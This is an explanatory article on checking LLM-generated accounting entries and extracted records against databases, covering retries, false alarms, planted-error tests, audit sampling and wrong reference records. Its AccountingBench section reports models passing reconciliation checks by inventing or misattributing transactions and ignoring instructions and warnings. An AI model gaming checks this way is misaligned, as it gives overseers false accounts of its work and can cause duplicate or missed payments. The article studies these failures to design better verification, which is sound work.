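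Rerunning a database comparison on the same draft doesn't help, because it gives the same verdict every time. An LLM judge may not, so a designer might take a majority vote of several judges. However, Iyengar proves that, with enough drafts to choose from, voting lowers the share of accepted outputs that are right if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong outputs by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened with real judges on one set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

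### Trying again with the error message

Most systems don't ask for a fresh draft. They send the model its failed draft and the error, which is cheaper and usually quicker to reach a pass. Suppose this turns a third of the failed drafts into wrong entries that match, and corrects the rest. These are the results for 1,000 invoices, ignoring differences in difficulty:

| Response to a failure | Right entries that pass | Wrong entries that pass | Residual error rate |
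|---|---|---|---|
| Hold it for a person | 800 | 50 | 5.9% |
| Ask for fresh drafts until one passes | 941 | 59 | 5.9% |
| Have the model revise the failed draft | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |

The one-third is an assumption, but it's easy to see how such revisions arise. Suppose the model reads supplier 2217's invoice for filters by mistake and drafts an entry for $480 of repairs. The amount doesn't match the compressor's record, and the error message gives the expected amount, so the model changes $480 to $4,800 and keeps "repairs". This change removes the only sign that the model had read the wrong invoice.

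A revision can also make a correct answer wrong. If the clerk typed $4,080 into the database and the model correctly read $4,800, the message will prompt the model to explain a difference it didn't cause. A model that defers to the database will change the amount to $4,080, and the system will then pass the wrong amount.

The repair pass in *VERITYGATE* raised the share of passing claims more than it improved the explanations. In the accounting test by Tumpati and colleagues, feedback made models worse at reporting contradictions. Neither result measures how often a revision turns a detectable error into a hidden one, so a company has to measure that on its own data.

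Some precautions are easy to add. The message can name the field that failed without giving the stored value, so the model has to go back to the invoice. The software can rerun every check on the revised entry, not only the one that failed. It can also keep the original draft, because a reviewer would want to see a change from $4,800 to $4,080.

### Balances that agree for the wrong reason

The danger grows when a model can keep working until a total agrees. Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, saw this in 2025 with AccountingBench, a test in which models closed a real software company's books each month for a year. The details here come from a trade press article, Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), and from a copy on frontpage of an online discussion in which readers quoted Penrose's report and team members answered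 questions.

The models could query the company's transactions and write their own code. At each close, they had to reconcile the ledger by explaining any difference between an account's balance in the ledger and on the bank's statement. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those of human accountants. By the end, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

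Yet the models had consistently passed the reconciliation checks. According to passages that readers quoted, they could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". In one log, a model gave up on a confusing difference and decided to look for an old transaction of the right size, which the instructions forbade. One member of the team wrote that explicit warnings against gaming the checks reduced it at first, but the models eventually ignored them.

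A model can easily match a total with the wrong entries because many sets of entries add up to the same amount. Suppose the bank statement shows that $4,800 left the account on 20 March, and the ledger has no such payment. The money paid Norlund's invoice for the hire of a cooling unit. If the model instead records it against Norland's compressor invoice, which is also for $4,800, the balances agree to the cent. But the ledger shows the compressor as paid and the hire as unpaid, so the company may pay Norlund twice and Norland not at all.

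Errors in one month also made the next month's close harder. The team cleared the model's working memory every month, but each close started from the balances the model had left. A team member described a bank account whose opening balance differed from the statement by more than $100,000. The models tended to do nothing about such differences or to try a quick fix without cleaning up the data.

AccountingBench is now of historical interest. It covered one company, the published chart shows the best of three runs, and neither account gives a figure for how often a model forced a balance. People also force balances, and commenters pointed out that bookkeepers use the word "plug" for an entry whose only purpose is to make the books agree.

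Newer models still lose track of discrepancies, though in a different way. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, from July 2026, tests models on month-end accounting for invented companies. Mercor reports that a model might identify a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in its final ledger entry. It attributes most of the three best models' failures to reasoning, from 59.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to 79.2% for Anthropic's Fable 5. A check on the total wouldn't reveal a discrepancy that the model found and then left out, though these results aren't evidence that the models force balances.

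A better check matches each ledger line to its own bank transaction, using the payee and the reference as well as the amount. The model should also be allowed to leave a difference unresolved. If "unexplained difference of $4,800" counts as a valid answer and goes to an accountant, the model is less likely to force a match.

### Sending failures to a person

A person can often resolve a failed check by reading the source document. But people's time is limited, and how much of it a check wastes depends mainly on how many false alarms it raises.

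*HALLMARK* (2026) shows that software for detecting invented references in scientific papers mostly flags genuine ones when invented references are rare. If about 2% of references are invented, which the study uses as a realistic share, the best tools find one invented reference for every 6 to 10 they flag. The most aggressive tools detect at least 87% of invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of the references they flag is invented.

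The arithmetic is the same for ledger entries. Suppose 20 of 1,000 are wrong, and the check catches 90% of them but also rejects 10% of the right ones:

| Change to the check | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Catch 95% of errors instead of 90% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Reject 2% of right entries instead of 10% | 18 | about 20 | 48% |

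Catching more errors barely changes the reviewer's day, while cutting false alarms removes nearly 80 pointless reviews.

An LLM used as the checker may also raise more false alarms on anything new. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on a second set of references that included more recent papers, because models with earlier training data tended to flag unfamiliar references. Claude Opus 4.7, which has more recent training data, had a rate of 7.3% on the newer set. A lookup in the company's own supplier table doesn't have this problem, as long as someone has entered the new supplier.

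### Planting errors to find out what the check catches

The share of entries a check rejects doesn't show how well it works. A check that rejects 8% of entries might be catching nearly every error or mostly raising false alarms. To find out, a tester copies outputs that a person has confirmed are right, changes one thing in each copy and runs the check on the copies.

The tester should plant each type of error separately: a wrong digit, another supplier's number, last year's date, a valid but wrong account. Plausible mistakes make the best test. Booking a compressor to rent would make the check look good, because it breaks the company's rule on cooling contractors. The tester should book it to repairs instead, since that is the mistake a model would actually make.

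Suppose this gives catch rates of 95% for wrong values and 10% for misclassified entries, and the check rejects 2% of right outputs. If 1,000 outputs contain 60 wrong values and 40 misclassified entries, the results are:

| | Outputs | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Wrong value | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Misclassified | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 79 | 921 |

Of the 921 outputs that pass, 39 are wrong, which is an error rate of 4.2%, down from 10% before the check. But 36 of those 39 are misclassified entries. The overall catch rate, 61 of 100 errors, doesn't show that the remaining errors are nearly all of one type.

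The designer can also use catch rates by type to decide what to fix. Catching every wrong value would lower the residual rate only from 4.2% to 3.9%, while catching half of the misclassified entries would lower it to 2.5%.

If the tester plants 100 misclassified entries and the check catches 10, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. An average rate can also hide large differences between routine and difficult invoices, so it is worth planting errors in both. Iyengar found that LLM judges' accuracy varied with problem difficulty, and that using one average rate for all problems biased forecasts.

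You can't learn from planted errors how often a model makes each type of mistake, which matters at least as much as the catch rates. Public Accountant describes a test by Digits, an accounting software company, in which none of 19 general-purpose models put more than 70% of 17,792 real transactions in the right category. Digits sells a competing product, and the models are at least a year old. But if 300 of the 1,000 outputs were misclassified instead of 40, the check would pass 900 outputs at the same catch rates, and 273 of them (30%) would be wrong.

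### What a "verified" mark does to reviewers

The 36 misclassified entries may be labeled "verified". *VERITYGATE* warns that this label can give "false assurance", because it means only that the declared names, numbers and evidence match the stored data. Gupta wants products to explain this to their users. The study doesn't measure how the label affects people, because its raters judged each claim without knowing the software's result.

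The effect could cancel the benefit of the check for some errors. Suppose that, without the check, a reviewer reads every entry and spots half of the 40 misclassified ones, leaving 20. With the check, 36 of the 40 reach the reviewer with a mark. If the mark makes the reviewer less careful, so that they spot only a fifth of these, about 29 remain. The company would then have more entries in the wrong account than it had without the check, although fewer entries would have the wrong amount.

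These rates are invented, but they show how a small drop in the reviewer's detection rate could make the check counterproductive. If the reviewer spotted less than 44% of the misclassified entries instead of 50%, the company would end up with more of them than without the check.

It should help to replace the green tick with a label that states what was checked, such as "Amount and supplier match the invoice; account not checked". The label takes up more room, but it shows the reviewer which part still needs reading.

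A company can test this by showing the marks to half of its reviewers, chosen at random, and planting misclassified entries in everyone's work. It must remove the planted entries before anyone posts them to the ledger. With 100 in each group, a fall from 50% to 20% would be obvious. Detecting a fall from 50% to 44% would take roughly 1,100 in each group, so a small trial that finds no difference is only weak evidence that the marks do no harm.

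Reviewers also make mistakes when an output has no mark. When Gupta's three raters checked names and numbers against the evidence, which takes only careful reading, pairs of raters agreed 74% of the time on average.

### Auditing a random sample of passes

Planted errors cover only the mistakes the tester thought of. To find others, an auditor has to take a random sample of the outputs that passed and work out whether each is right. This requires the original invoices and the company's policy, because comparing the outputs with the database again would only repeat the check. The auditor should choose an account for each invoice before seeing the model's choice.

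In the example with 921 passes, a sample of 300 would contain about 13 wrong entries. The company could then estimate a residual error rate of 4.3%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%.

Suppose instead that the auditor finds no errors in 300. It is tempting to conclude that there are none. But if 1% of all passes were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 right ones would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If 1% of entries were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so a clean sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. At 10,000 entries a month, that rate would mean 100 wrong entries a month. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of n entries rules out error rates above roughly 3 / n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes a clean sample of about 3,000.

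The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor overlooks half of them, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 2%. Planting a few known errors in the sample shows roughly how many the auditor misses.

A purely random sample can contain few of the riskiest outputs. In the earlier example with easy and hard invoices, 150 of the 1,000 entries needed a retry, so a random sample of 100 would include only about 15 of them. An auditor could take 100 from the retried entries and 100 from the others, then weight the two results by the size of each group:

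(850 × 5.9% + 150 × 18%) / 1,000 = 7.7%

Without the weights, the average would be 12%, which overstates the problem because half of the sample came from the worst 15% of entries.

### When the record is wrong

All of these figures treat the database as right. Two hospital studies suggest how far off that can be.

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read German medical notes about prostate cancer patients. They compared the values it extracted with those staff had entered in a research database. An experienced medical physicist also checked the database entries for the ten test patients. About 7.5% of these entries needed correction, most often the date of diagnosis or the date of a score for how well the patient could manage daily life.

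The sample is tiny and comes from one hospital. Some of the corrections also filled in a field that staff had left empty or marked as unknown, so 7.5% isn't the share of entries with a wrong value. Even so, an error rate anywhere near this changes what a mismatch means. Suppose a model gets 40 of 1,000 values wrong and the database has 75 wrong, and the errors are unrelated:

| | Record right | Record wrong |
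|---|---|---|
| Model right | 888 | 72 |
| Model wrong | 37 | 3 |

There are up to 112 mismatches, and in 72 of them (64%) the model is right and the record is wrong. A system that automatically replaced the model's value with the record's would therefore introduce more errors than it fixed. If the model had gotten 100 values wrong, it would be right in only about 40% of mismatches. As the model improves, the record is wrong in a larger share of failed checks.

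An error or gap in the database is not enough reason to replace the entry with the model's answer. Among the first 90 patients, Nachbar and colleagues looked at 24 for whom the model had supplied a baseline date for the daily-life score but the database had none. The information was in the notes for 23 of them, so staff had not entered it. But the model's date was right for only 14. A check that treated every empty field as a contradiction would have rejected those 14 dates, and a system that filled every gap with the model's answer would have stored 10 wrong ones. One of the wrong dates was 1 January 1901, the placeholder that the model gives for an unknown date.

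The database seems to contain placeholders too. Nine of the ten diagnosis dates in the test group fall on the first day of a month, probably because the notes often gave only the month. If so, requiring the exact day to match would test for something the hospital never knew. For such fields, the software should compare only the month and year.

A record can also be accurate but contain different information from what a study needs. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025) wanted to identify hospital patients who had lived in a care facility, such as a nursing home, during the previous year. These patients are more likely to carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The hospitals' database has a field for where each patient was admitted from, which seems like a natural record to check against.

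In 1,017 notes from one hospital group, human reviewers found 76 such patients. GPT-4 Turbo found 74 of them, while the admission field identified only 25. A verification layer that compared the model's "yes" with that field would have rejected at least 49 of the 74 correct answers. This is partly because the field would correctly show "home" for someone who left a nursing home in spring and came to the hospital from their own house in autumn, even though that person belongs in the study.

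The human reviewers also made mistakes. At a second hospital, Goodman and colleagues ran an improved prompt on 1,067 notes. The model answered "yes" for 41 patients whom a reviewer had marked "no". The team reread those notes and found that the model was right about 35 of these patients. It was also right about two of the three patients it had marked "no" and a reviewer had marked "yes". The rereading raised the share of the model's "yes" answers judged correct from 45 of 86 (52%) to 80 of 86 (93%).

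This is a strong argument for sending mismatches to someone who can read the source and correct whichever side is wrong. The reviewer should log whether the output, the link, the record or the matching rule caused each mismatch. If the same database field is repeatedly wrong, it isn't reliable enough to use as a reference until someone has cleaned it up.

But rereading only the disagreements misses errors that the model and the reviewer share. Goodman and colleagues declined to recalculate the model's accuracy because nobody had reread the 1,023 notes on which the two agreed. If both had overlooked the same abbreviation for a nursing home, the error would be in one of those notes. Their reviewers took 2.5 minutes per note on average, so rereading a random 300 of the 1,023 would have taken about twelve and a half hours.
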